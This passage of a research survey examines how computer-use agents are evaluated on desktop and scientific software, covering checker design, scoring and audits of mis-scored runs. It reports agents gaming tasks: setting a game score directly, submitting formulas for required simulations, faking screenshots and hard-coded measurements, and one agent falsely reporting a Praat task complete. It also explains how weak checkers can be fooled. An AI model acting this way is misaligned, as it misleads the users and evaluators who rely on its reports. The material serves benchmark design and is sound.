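Graphical agents failed for other reasons. About 61% of their failures came from carrying out a procedure wrongly or incompletely, and the rest from not finding the right control. On a task that required a four-page diagram, the graphical agents ran out of steps with most of it unbuilt, while the command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly. Written instructions for each menu and dialog raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, but cut the average time by about a fifth.

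The study has two limits as evidence about scientific software. Its applications are mostly for office, media and design work. The closest to research are FreeCAD, for engineering models, and CloudCompare, for three-dimensional scans, and in their category the best command-line agent led the best overall graphical agent by 67.3% to 46.9%. The more important limit is that the command-line agents could use only a restricted set of skills. A scientist's agent would usually be free to write Python, which the study deliberately excludes.

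### Giving agents a choice of tools

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds 158 tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. At every step, the agent can use a relevant tool or continue clicking. One tool installs an extension in a code editor in a single step, while a person would need at least four.

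Tools helped most for the agents that were weakest at clicking. With a limit of 50 steps, adding tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 12.8% to 25.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was much better at clicking, improved from 40.1% to 43.3%. Some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, because some of the tools began as code that o3 had written to solve OSWorld's own tasks, although reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task.

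Jia and colleagues also report that the best "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3% and take this as a sign that models use tools too little. But this rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent both made the right choice about using tools and completed the task. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the 36.3% rate, completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it couldn't have scored above 43.3%. It chose correctly in about five-sixths of the tasks it completed, which is a fairly good record.

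The harness normally showed only the tools for the current application. When it listed all 158 tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Combining tools was difficult. On tasks that needed four rounds of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 16.7% with tools and none by clicking.

### Rebuilding the interface for agents

If missing or badly described commands cause so many failures, better commands might prevent some of them. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) first looked for the features that make an interface easy for an agent to use. They used old software releases as a natural experiment, having agents attempt the same tasks in four releases of six applications. The agents worked through each program's software development kit (SDK), the library of functions programmers use to control it from code.

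Both models scored higher with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. The gain was largest in QGIS, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33% in version 3.10 to 65% in version 3.44. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in fixed intervals. In the old version, the agent had to construct eleven classes by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. The new version has a function that builds the classes from the interval width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns. The experiment can't rule out that the models had also seen more code for recent releases in training.

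Wu and colleagues identified three useful properties from the recorded runs. The agent should be able to find an operation and learn how to call it while the program is running. Operations should match what users want to do, so that one call replaces a long chain of calls. And the agent should be able to read back whatever it can change. The newest releases were still weak on this last property. QGIS, for example, has a function that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that returns it.

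They then built a system called ANIS, which produces a new set of commands for an installed program in four steps:

1. It collects possible operations from the running program, including its registered functions, object properties and menus.
2. A language model writes a command for each one, and ANIS runs the command in the program.
3. ANIS saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there.
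4. It groups the commands by the objects they act on and, where possible, pairs each command that changes a property with one that reads it.

This takes between 17 and 36 hours per application. Later, when the same sequence of commands appears in at least three requests and serves a common purpose, ANIS packages it as a single command. In QGIS, one such command creates a print layout with its map, legend, scale bar and title.

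The model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 68.5% of 368 tasks in eight applications with the ordinary SDK, 72.3% with the basic ANIS commands and 74.5% with the packaged ones. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The first gain was only about 14 tasks, but the agent used far fewer tokens (words or parts of words), down from 84,400 per task to 22,600. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the commands for reading back the state, success with the basic commands fell from 72.3% to 60.3%.

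QGIS, the only mapping program in the set, improved from 68.5% to 81.5%. FreeCAD fell from 96.8% with the SDK to 77.4%. Its operations often depend on earlier sketches and features, and ANIS couldn't always recreate those conditions when it tested a command, so it discarded some commands that the agent needed. Many scientific programs have similar dependencies. A segmentation tool may need a loaded scan and a selected region before it can run, so ANIS might well have the same problem there.

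### Does scripting around the interface count?

Epoch AI examined how much of OSWorld requires the graphical interface. One author went through every task and the other reviewed a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A few lines of Python will do that, and the checker accepts the result. A rising OSWorld score may therefore reflect better scripting as much as better use of the screen.

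Leaderboards only partly separate clicking from running code. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results, has a category for models without an accessibility tree or a special channel for running code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% there in a single run. But an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard can usually open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw agents without code tools download Python packages, so a model in this category did not necessarily do the work by clicking.

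Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents "mostly avoid the interface" because they can't use it as well as people do. Its examples come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 long workflows. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the page sends its data and submitted the reservation there. In a task that involved playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set the score directly. The company argues that such workarounds waste computation, can have side effects that the software's designers didn't plan for, and fail when an agent can only use the screen. It sells an alternative, a model that operates interfaces visually, and it gives no count to support its claim that agents bypassed the interface in most of the tasks.

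The opposing case is that a scientist wants a correct segmentation or a converged simulation and has no reason to care whether the agent clicked. Epoch AI makes the related point that using a terminal is part of using a computer. Scripts also suit research better because a colleague can read and rerun them, while a series of clicks usually leaves no such record. The claim about wasted computation is also doubtful, at least where good commands exist. The command-line agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues were more than twice as fast, and ANIS cut the text that agents processed by about three-quarters.

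The second view is more convincing for most data analysis. An agent that runs OpenFOAM from a terminal is using it as an expert would. But the argument requires an alternative to the graphical interface, and some laboratory instruments can be operated only through a control panel. A score that agents earned largely through Python is weak evidence that they could operate such a panel. The game example differs because the shortcut replaced what the user had asked for. A scientific equivalent would be typing a plausible number into the results file without taking the measurement.

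Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by reporting graphical-only tasks separately. They could start with the 24 in *OSWorld-Science*, although so few tasks would give only a rough estimate. The graphical half of the matched study is better evidence for now. Its agents were told not to use scripts, and the best one completed 59.1% of the tasks, so current models have real skill with graphical interfaces, at least in everyday desktop programs.

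## How a finished task is checked

Whether an agent clicks or types, most checkers examine only what it leaves behind. In the notation of *OSWorld-Science*,

score = E_g(s_T, F_T)

where the checker E_g for goal *g* turns the final state s_T and the output files F_T into a number from 0 to 1.

A checker usually breaks the goal into conditions c₁, c₂, … cₙ, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A binary checker in effect multiplies them, so one failed condition makes the score 0. A checker that gives partial credit often uses a weighted sum, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

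How an episode ends can determine its score before the checker opens a file. In OSWorld-Science, Kimi K3 wrote an answer to the NMR task at step 98 and was still reviewing it at step 100, when its agent program ended the run with FAIL. The run scored 0 without any check of the answer. The team later ran the checker on the same file, which scored 0.75.

### Checks on a program's state

The checks in *ScienceBoard* are short enough to read line by line. Each condition specifies where to look, which value to read, what it should be and, if equality is too strict, how to compare the two. Sun and colleagues wrote templates for exact matches, ranges, numerical tolerances and file comparisons, then filled one in for each task. The scripts printed in the paper are simplified, so the full versions may close some of the gaps described here.

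The check for the Celestia date task accepts any Julian date less than one day from 2400000, which means any moment between noon on 15 November and noon on 17 November 1858. Some tolerance is necessary because Celestia's clock keeps running. At normal speed it advances about 0.0007 of a day per minute, so a test for equality would fail almost every correct run.

A tolerance of a few minutes would have been enough for that purpose, and a full day lets some errors through. An agent that enters the right day but the wrong hour passes. An agent that mistypes the date as 2399999 also passes, because the running clock brings it inside the window a moment later. The check would also reject an agent that set the date correctly but left the simulation running at a day per second.

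**The solar eclipse.** Another task is to approach the Earth and display a solar eclipse. Its check has four conditions:

- the distance to the Earth is below 450,000 (presumably kilometres, which would include the Moon's orbit);
- the Sun is not visible;
- the Moon is visible;
- a further number is above 0.99.

Under the agent's instructions for Celestia tasks, an object counts as displayed if its centre is inside the window and nothing blocks it. The Sun is therefore "not visible" when the Moon covers it or when the camera points away from it. An ordinary view of the Moon with the Sun behind the camera would meet the first three conditions, so the fourth has to exclude that view.

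*ScienceBoard* doesn't state what the fourth number measures. It may be the cosine of the angle between the Sun and the Moon as seen from the camera, which is a common measure of alignment. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees, roughly 16 times the width of the Sun or the Moon as seen from Earth. The check could then pass with the Moon near the edge of the window, the Sun just outside it, and no eclipse on the screen. An agent could also fly the camera into the Moon's shadow on any day of the year, where the Moon would hide the Sun although nobody on Earth would see an eclipse.

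The check also rejects some real eclipses. In a slight partial eclipse the Sun's centre stays uncovered, so the Sun counts as visible and the run fails. A view from space of the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth is a reasonable way to display an eclipse, but it fails if the Moon itself is outside the window.

*ScienceBoard* includes a ChimeraX task that asks the agent to select all the water molecules in a structure and draw their centroid, the average of their positions, with a radius of 1 ångström. The checker compares the list of selected atoms with the expected list, then compares the drawn object's stored numbers with 13.0012, 1.7766, 21.3672 and 1. The first three are coordinates and the last matches the radius. These numbers stay the same when the camera turns, whereas a comparison of screenshots would reject most correct views because a protein looks different from every angle.

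This check doesn't test what a person can see, so it would accept a scene in which the protein hides the centroid. It would probably reject a correct drawing if the agent had closed the structure and reopened it under a different model number, because each atom's identifier begins with its model number.

For theorem-proving tasks in Lean, the main test is whether the agent's proof compiles. One task is to prove that a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. The test accepts any valid argument, including one the task writer never considered. It rarely rejects a good proof, although a proof written for another version of the library may fail because a lemma was renamed.

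The greater danger is accepting an invalid proof. The task file contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which compiles with only a warning. The untouched file would therefore pass if compiling were the only test. An agent could also weaken the theorem until it became trivial, or add the result as an axiom. A careful checker therefore compares the theorem with the original and has Lean list the axioms that the proof uses.

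**Side effects.** The Julian date check reads one value and does not detect anything else the agent may have changed. Some other checks cover more. For the task of deleting a point in the Mediterranean, the checker prints a table of the coordinates of every point on the map and compares all of it with the expected table, so an agent that deletes the right point and also a second one fails. But a harmless change elsewhere in the table, such as different numbering, would also cause a failure.

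On impossible tasks, where FAIL is the correct answer, an agent that gives up on everything gets full marks.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to allow legitimate variation, such as a running clock or different rounding, and narrow enough to exclude the mistakes the task is meant to detect. Setting it requires knowledge of the field, as the astronomy tasks in *OSWorld-Science* show.

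In the quasar task, the agent counts the photons in a circle with a radius of 5 arcseconds and estimates the background from a ring between 20 and 60 arcseconds. The ring has (60² − 20²) / 5² = 128 times the area of the circle. The circle contains 1,427 counts and the ring 265, so the background inside the circle is 265 / 128 ≈ 2.07 counts. The reference answer is 1424.92. An answer within 0.5 of it scores 1, and one within 1.5 scores 0.25.

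Both limits are smaller than the gap between the reference and the raw count, so an agent that forgets to subtract the background scores 0. But the limits are far stricter than the quasar data can justify. The random uncertainty in a count of 1,427 photons is about its square root, 38, so an astronomer couldn't distinguish 1,427 from 1,425. The tolerance tests whether the agent followed the procedure, which is reasonable in a test of software use, but it doesn't measure how wrong the physical conclusion would be.

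A related task asks for a point on the readout streak, a faint line that a bright source leaves across the detector. A point within 3 pixels of the line scores 1, and a point within 8 pixels scores 0.25. The streak is tilted by 6.1 degrees, and assuming it is vertical puts the point at least 38.8 pixels away, which scores 0. GPT-6 Astra noticed the tilt and placed its point 8.6 pixels from the line, but it also scored 0, so the score doesn't distinguish its small error from the much larger one.

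Checking is harder in speech analysis, because experts may disagree about the correct answer. In one Praat task, the agent marks where the vocal folds start to vibrate in four recorded words. The tolerance is 2 milliseconds for "bat" and "bit" and 5 milliseconds for "Pat" and "pit". One cycle of vibration lasts 4.1 milliseconds in "bat" and 4.7 in "bit", and in both words a small first pulse comes before a larger one. Claude Fable 5.1 marked the larger pulse and failed on both words. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the tolerance on "bit" by 0.08 milliseconds.

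Those failures depend partly on a convention about which pulse counts as the start. *OSWorld-Science* recommends that such tasks define the landmark more exactly, for example as the point where the waveform crosses zero at the start of the first cycle. That would be fairer than widening the tolerance, which would also accept careless placements.

Sometimes no tolerance can separate answers produced by the required method from answers produced by a forbidden one. The fluid-dynamics tasks in ANSYS Fluent give credit for values within 0.1% of the reference. In a heat-conduction task, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated the answer from a formula, which the instructions forbid. The formula differs from Fluent's solution by at most 0.003%, so the run received full credit. A tolerance narrow enough to reject that answer could also reject valid simulations over small numerical differences.

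### Artifacts that need more than a comparison

The designers of the OpenFOAM tasks found a better way to test where a simulation result came from. The checker applies four tests, which *OSWorld-Science* calls gates, to the two tables of results from the coarse and fine meshes:

1. **Format.** Every row must match a cell of the mesh, and values must have at least eight significant digits.
2. **Fixed point.** The checker loads the agent's solution into the designers' own solver set-up and restarts it. A finished solution satisfies the solver's equations, so further iterations should leave it essentially unchanged.
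3. **Physics.** The checker computes quantities of interest from both tables. They must converge between the two meshes and fall within a reference band on each.
4. **Shortcuts.** The checker looks for signs of copying, such as a fine solution interpolated from the coarse one.

The second gate makes it hard to pass off a plausible-looking substitute as a simulation, without requiring the agent to follow a particular series of steps. A restart can reveal that a result came from a textbook formula, because the formula solves the continuous equations while the solver works with an approximation of them on a particular mesh. In four runs, GPT-5.6 models submitted a formula or the output of their own code in place of the required simulation, and none of these runs received full credit.

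The gates can fail a run whose physics is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol computed the right solution for turbulent flow in a channel but exported it through a converter that prints six digits. It failed the format gate, and the rounding also made it fail the fixed-point gate. When the team replayed another model's equivalent run on the same task, the score was 1 with twelve digits and 0.125 with six. The failure was legitimate because the instructions had stated the eight-digit rule. But few engineers would care about the seventh digit of a velocity, and the low score does little to show whether the model could set up the flow.

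**Molecular structures** need a different kind of comparison because the same molecule can be correctly described in many ways. In SMILES notation, both "CCO" and "OCC" mean ethanol. A checker can convert the answer and the reference to a standard identifier, such as an InChIKey, before comparing them. In one chemistry task, the agent has to extract a table of 17 compounds from a paper about the drug lenacapavir. The compounds share a scaffold and differ in one attached group. The checker tests every row, and Claude Opus 5 got all 17 right and scored 1.

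An exact match is often the right standard in chemistry, since molecules that differ only in the arrangement of groups around one atom can have different biological effects. But it doesn't show how close an answer was. The archangiumide run, for example, scored 0 only because its stereochemistry was wrong. The first block of an InChIKey encodes the connections between atoms and a later block covers stereochemistry, so a checker could easily give separate credit for each.

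**Segmentation masks** rarely match exactly, even when two specialists outline the same tumour, so evaluators usually measure their overlap. If the reference mask and the agent's mask each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, or 160 / 200 = 0.80. Another common measure, intersection over union, divides the shared area by the total area covered, which gives 80 / 120 = 0.67. With a pass mark of 0.75, the agent's mask would pass on Dice but fail on intersection over union. *OSWorld-Science* lists masks among its artifacts but doesn't state which formula or threshold it uses.

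**Plots** are hard to check for a similar reason. Two correct plots can differ in colours, fonts and axis limits, so comparing pixels is a poor test. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by requesting the plotted data as a separate file, as the OpenFOAM tasks do with their tables. However, checking that file doesn't show whether the plot is readable or misleading.

**Statistics** tasks are harder to check than they look, because the numerical answer is often only part of the deliverable. In one OSWorld-Science task, the agent must write a reusable routine that chooses a statistical test from the study design and sample size, then report the results for two data files to ten significant figures. The checker tested the routine by requiring a file of at least 300 bytes, and it accepted a 639-byte file that contained only comments. It also accepted code written to look like SAS when the reported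 numbers came from a Python library. *OSWorld-Science* concludes that checkers should run the submitted program or analyse what it does. Running the routine on a third data file that the agent had never seen would directly test whether it is reusable.

### Binary scores and partial credit

*ScienceBoard* returns only "complete" or "fail", and Sun and colleagues name this as a limitation. An agent that gets most of the way and fails at the last step receives the same 0 as one that never opens the program. *OSWorld-Science* gives partial credit on many tasks. The choice affects more than the size of the numbers, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt four tasks:

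| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Tasks completed** | **50%** | **25%** |
| **Average partial credit** | **50%** | **85%** |

Agent A scores higher under binary scoring, but agent B is far ahead under partial credit. A researcher who reviews and repairs every result might well prefer B. A could be the better choice for an automated pipeline that passes each result to the next stage, because three of B's four results contain an error.

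The scoring rule can decide the order of models with real scores too. On the six QGIS tasks in *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Opus 5 completed three and Claude Fable 5.1 completed two, but Fable had the higher average score, at 68.1% compared with 61.6%. With one run per task, a gap of one completed task is weak evidence about which model is better at mapping. Whether a task counts as completed also depends on a score threshold. On a task to trace a road network, Opus's score of 0.90 counted as a success and Fable's 0.76 did not.

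The main argument for partial credit is that it can distinguish between models that all fail a task. No model received full credit on 40 of the 128 OSWorld-Science tasks with released trajectories. A binary score gives all 12 models the same result on those tasks, even if some nearly finished and others did nothing useful.

The main argument against partial credit is that the weights are partly arbitrary and vary between tasks. In the OpenFOAM tasks, each passed gate earns 0.0625 unless all four pass, so three out of four gives 0.1875. In an astronomy task with four quantities, three correct answers give 0.75. The benchmark then averages these scores as if they measured the same thing.

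Partial credit can also reward very little work. The Praat tasks give 0.1 for returning the audio unchanged, and 15 of the 24 runs received that credit without saving any annotation. In a Fluent task, the agent has to calculate how a cylinder's shape affects its drag. Two-thirds of the credit is for the number of iterations in the calculation, and the other third is for the drag. GPT-5.6 Terra set up the calculation incorrectly and still scored 0.33, because it could obtain the drag from the flow solution the designers had supplied.

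Even in this benchmark, many tasks are still scored all or nothing. In a protein database task, Kimi K3 passed nine of ten checks but scored 0 because it gave the length of a sequence as 216 instead of 315. The best model's result of 73.7% is therefore an average of binary and partial scores, not the share of tasks completed. Reporting both the completion rate and the average credit would take almost no extra work and would prevent most of the confusion.

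### Checking the process

A check of the final result can't always show whether the agent followed the rules, so evaluators can also examine the trajectory. *ScienceBoard* does this to a limited extent by checking some inputs and outputs during the workflow, although the final state determines the outcome.

Process checks are most useful when the method is part of the task. The Praat tasks forbid scripts, but an annotation file made with a script could be identical to one made by hand. The trajectories showed that all nine runs that saved an annotation had obeyed the rule. The trajectory also revealed the forbidden formula in the Fluent task after the output had passed.

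The main drawback of checking how an agent did a task is the manual work involved. A recorded click contains coordinates but not the name of the program underneath, so software can't reliably work out from the log which application an agent used. When OSWorld-Science counted the statistics runs that had used a graphical application, the executed code identified 22 of the 26, and the other four had to be read in full. Rules about the process can also penalise valid methods that the task writer didn't expect.

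Designers can sometimes get the same information from the output. In the Fluent task, for example, the correct iteration count is 27, but if the agent doesn't select the cylinder wall, the calculation stops after one iteration, so designers can detect the error without reading the trajectory. This only works for mistakes they have foreseen, and an exact count may change between solver versions.

### Models as judges

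A vision-language model can also check the finished task. It receives the instruction, some screenshots or output files and perhaps a list of criteria, and returns a score with reasons. *ScienceBoard* proposes using such judges to assign partial credit and give richer feedback, but leaves them to future work.

A model judge needs much less custom code than a checking program. It could also assess whether a plot is readable or a report supports its conclusion, which are hard to express as conditions on a file. However, a program takes a lot of work to write but very little compute to run, whereas a judge needs a new model call for every verdict and may have to process 100 screenshots for a 100-step run. The same judge may also give different scores to the same run, and replacing it with a newer model can make old and new results incomparable.

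With scientific software, a judge that sees only the screen also can't detect a wrong voxel coordinate or missing digits in an exported table. It may also rely on the agent's own account of its work. In one Praat run, MiniMax M3 clicked a code editor's icon by mistake. For the next 26 steps, it described labelling the sound and saving the file while the screenshots still showed the editor. It then reported the task as complete. A judge that relied on the description could have passed the run, but a program that looked for the saved file would have found nothing.

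Programs are the better choice for checking anything they can measure, such as coordinates, file contents and numerical results. A judge is more useful for other qualities, provided that it sees the actual artifacts and specialists have compared a sample of its verdicts with their own.

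## How often the verdict is wrong

A checker gives a false negative when it fails a run in which the agent completed the task, and a false positive when it passes a run in which the agent didn't. *OSWorld-Science* documents both kinds of error, such as the NMR answer that scored 0 before any checker read it and the comment-only file that counted as a statistical routine. To learn how common these errors are, researchers have to judge a sample of the runs again.

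### An audit of 150 failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampling 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, its image-based counterpart; WorkArena, which uses the business platform ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web.

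Each run received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task (an impossible instruction, an outdated reference answer or an environment that blocked the agent), or unclear. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs from the recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots, without seeing each other's answers. Two groups of people, also blind, then labelled all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided it. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

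On these labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Sixteen were false negatives (10.7% of all verdicts) and seven were broken tasks (4.7%).

| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | False negatives | Broken tasks | Genuine failures | Unclear | Failures audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 23 |
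| OSWorld | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 47 | 0 | 57 |
| VisualWebArena | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| WorkArena | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| **All** | **15.3%** | **16** | **7** | **122** | **5** | **150** |

Dong and colleagues describe three cases. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error page from one search engine and a bot check from another. In OSWorld, a task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery.

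The WorkArena sample of 24 had no errors, possibly because its checkers read particular fields in database records, which leaves less room for a correct answer in an unexpected form. But that result is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. This range exaggerates the disagreement because the runs were chosen to include the hard cases. However, the published interval covers only sampling error, not the variation between labellers. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten, so an audit based on text logs alone could miss many of the errors.

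None of the 150 runs came from a scientific benchmark, so the results apply to ScienceBoard and OSWorld-Science only by analogy. OSWorld's rate is the most relevant, because both benchmarks borrowed its method of checking files and application state. The web runs, which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected for *AgentRewardBench*, are also dated, because their agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

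The more serious gap is that the audit covered only failures, so it can't be used to estimate false positives. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an auditor reading complete runs flagged serious task flaws in both passing and failing runs.

### Why the other 122 runs failed

Dong and colleagues also diagnosed the genuine failures, assigning each run to the earliest mistake that made it fail:

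| Stage | Mistake | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (35.2%) | Repeating a plan without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Violating the instruction | 18 |
| | Relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong place or control | 9 |
| | Using a tool wrongly or needing an unavailable action | 6 |
| | Losing information from earlier steps | 2 |
| Checking (39.3%) | Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 |
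| | Stopping too early | 8 |
| | Skipping or botching verification | 4 |
| Unassigned (11.5%) | Another cause, or too little evidence | 14 |

The largest category is repeating actions that have no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Grounding errors account for only nine runs, so better clicking alone would have helped few of these agents.

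The exact shares are less reliable than the audit's verdicts. The two models agreed only moderately on the diagnoses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for the verdicts. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) Some mistakes also fit more than one category. For example, an agent that repeatedly clicks just beside a button has made a grounding error and has also ignored the lack of response.

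Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag repeated actions on an unchanged screen, though they haven't tested one. Evaluators would need to use it carefully with scientific software, because the screen can stay the same for minutes while a simulation runs.

### Correcting a reported score

Suppose an agent has a reported success rate of 60% on 100 tasks, and OSWorld's audited error rates apply to its 40 failures. Then:

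- 40 × 8/57 = 5.6 of the failures were really successes;
- 40 × 2/57 = 1.4 of the tasks were impossible and shouldn't count.

Ignoring false positives, the corrected rate is

(60 + 5.6) / (100 − 1.4) = 66.5%

The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the false negatives alone would put the corrected rate between about 64% and 71%.

False positives pull the other way. If a share *f* of the 60 passes is wrong, the numerator becomes 60 × (1 − *f*) + 5.6:

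| Share of passes that are wrong | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% |
| 5% | 63.5% |
| 10.8% | 60.0% |
| 16.2% | 56.7% |

So about six or seven wrong passes in 100 tasks are enough to cancel the correction. The last row uses the rate that Lù and colleagues measured for the official checkers of five web benchmarks.

For OSWorld itself, the upward correction is probably about right. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) manually checked every run that passed the scripts in OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark, and found no false positives. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a reported score of 55.9% on 361 tasks, both annotators identified the same 34 false negatives. Counting those as successes raises the score to about 65%.

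The rejected runs were often reasonable solutions. One agent changed Chrome's language to Korean through shell commands instead of the settings menu. Another had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script rejected that name but accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

Those 34 runs are about 21% of the agent's failures, compared with 14% in the sample of Dong and colleagues. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the share depends on the agent as well as the checker. A strong agent completes more tasks, so there are more correct runs for the checker to reject. It also has fewer genuine failures, so the wrongly rejected runs make up a larger share of the total. Cui and colleagues also tested a much weaker agent, which scored 22.4%. Their published accuracy figures imply that only about 7% to 11% of its failures were false negatives.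 A correction based on weak agents will therefore tend to be too small for strong ones.

Checker errors can also change rankings. On WebArena, the official checkers gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6%. Expert annotators recruited by Lù and colleagues judged the same runs and ranked GPT-4o higher, at 42.3% to Qwen2.5-VL's 33.3%.

### How wrong work passes

In the simplest false positive, the agent passes without doing anything. If evaluators reuse a machine without restoring it, the checker may find a correct results file from an earlier run. Restoring a snapshot prevents this, but it doesn't help when a task's starting state already satisfies the check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found 23 such tasks among 146 in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and report them in *Veritas*. The correct response in these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and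 the checker tests only for that, so an agent that did nothing received full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same flaw in a benchmark that counted an empty response as a success. Running a do-nothing agent before release takes little effort and would reveal such tasks.

Other checkers test too little of the result. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the waypoints, a driving route passes.

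Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in scientific tasks when they audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One checker for survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death, searched the submitted script for five text patterns but never ran it. The checker passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Another checker, for a task that asked for a list of genes whose activity differs between two conditions, did not penalize false discoveries, so an agent could add any number of wrong genes without lowering its score. A third graded a simulation of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, without testing any physical invariant.

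Experiments confirmed that the checker accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one in 27 of the 82 tasks. Flaws that let wrong solutions pass were about three times as common as flaws that caused correct ones to be rejected. An honest agent may never produce the particular output that exposes a task's flaw, so the true rate of wrong passes could be much lower than one in three.

The closest evidence on scientific work comes from the same audit's test of Terminal-Bench Science, the command-line benchmark. For 39 tasks, Zhang and colleagues created 146 altered solutions, for example by cutting the reference script short, multiplying a number by 1.1 or emptying a file. The official tests rejected 100 and accepted 46. On review, five of those 46 failed to meet the stated requirements. The other 41 still met them all, often because the alteration had made no real difference. If the 100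 rejected solutions were all faulty, the tests accepted about 5% of the faulty solutions. That is a good result, but the alterations were crude, and a plausible analysis with a conceptual mistake is harder to catch.

Deliberate attacks succeed more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on checker errors, reports that a persistent attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. This figure measures how easily the tests can be fooled, but it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary agents fool them.

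An agent can also reach a correct-looking end state by an invalid route. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) graded 114 long desktop tasks, first by outcome alone and then with a model judge that also read the record of each run. With the judge, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 53.5% (61 tasks) to 33.3% (38 tasks). The judge gave no credit to runs with shortcuts such as fake screenshots, hard-coded measurements or a mock version of a required service. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the judge also scored qualities such as efficiency, and a low average could fail a run with sound results. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on outcome-only scores for such tasks.

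A checker can wrongly pass an agent even when the agent isn't cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find an artwork's place in a published list. The page it fetched contained only the introduction, but the agent stated a position anyway and claimed to have verified everything. The checker passed it. The paper classifies this as a weakness of the checker, separate from deliberate exploitation. The distinction matters less to a scientist, because the answer is unsupported either way.

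Stricter checks introduce new errors by rejecting correct answers. When researchers extended the tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the new tests rejected answers that the original tests had accepted. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only about half of those answers were wrong.

### How far to trust model judges

A model judge avoids some false negatives because it can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording. Lù and colleagues compared 12 such judges with expert labels on 1,302 web runs. Their GPT-4o judge recognised 83.1% of the true successes, while the official checkers recognised only 55.9%. But about 30% of the runs that the GPT-4o judge passed were failures, compared with 16.2% for the checkers. None of the 12 judges got this error rate below 30%.

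Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a different product but described it as the one requested, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge still counted it as bought.

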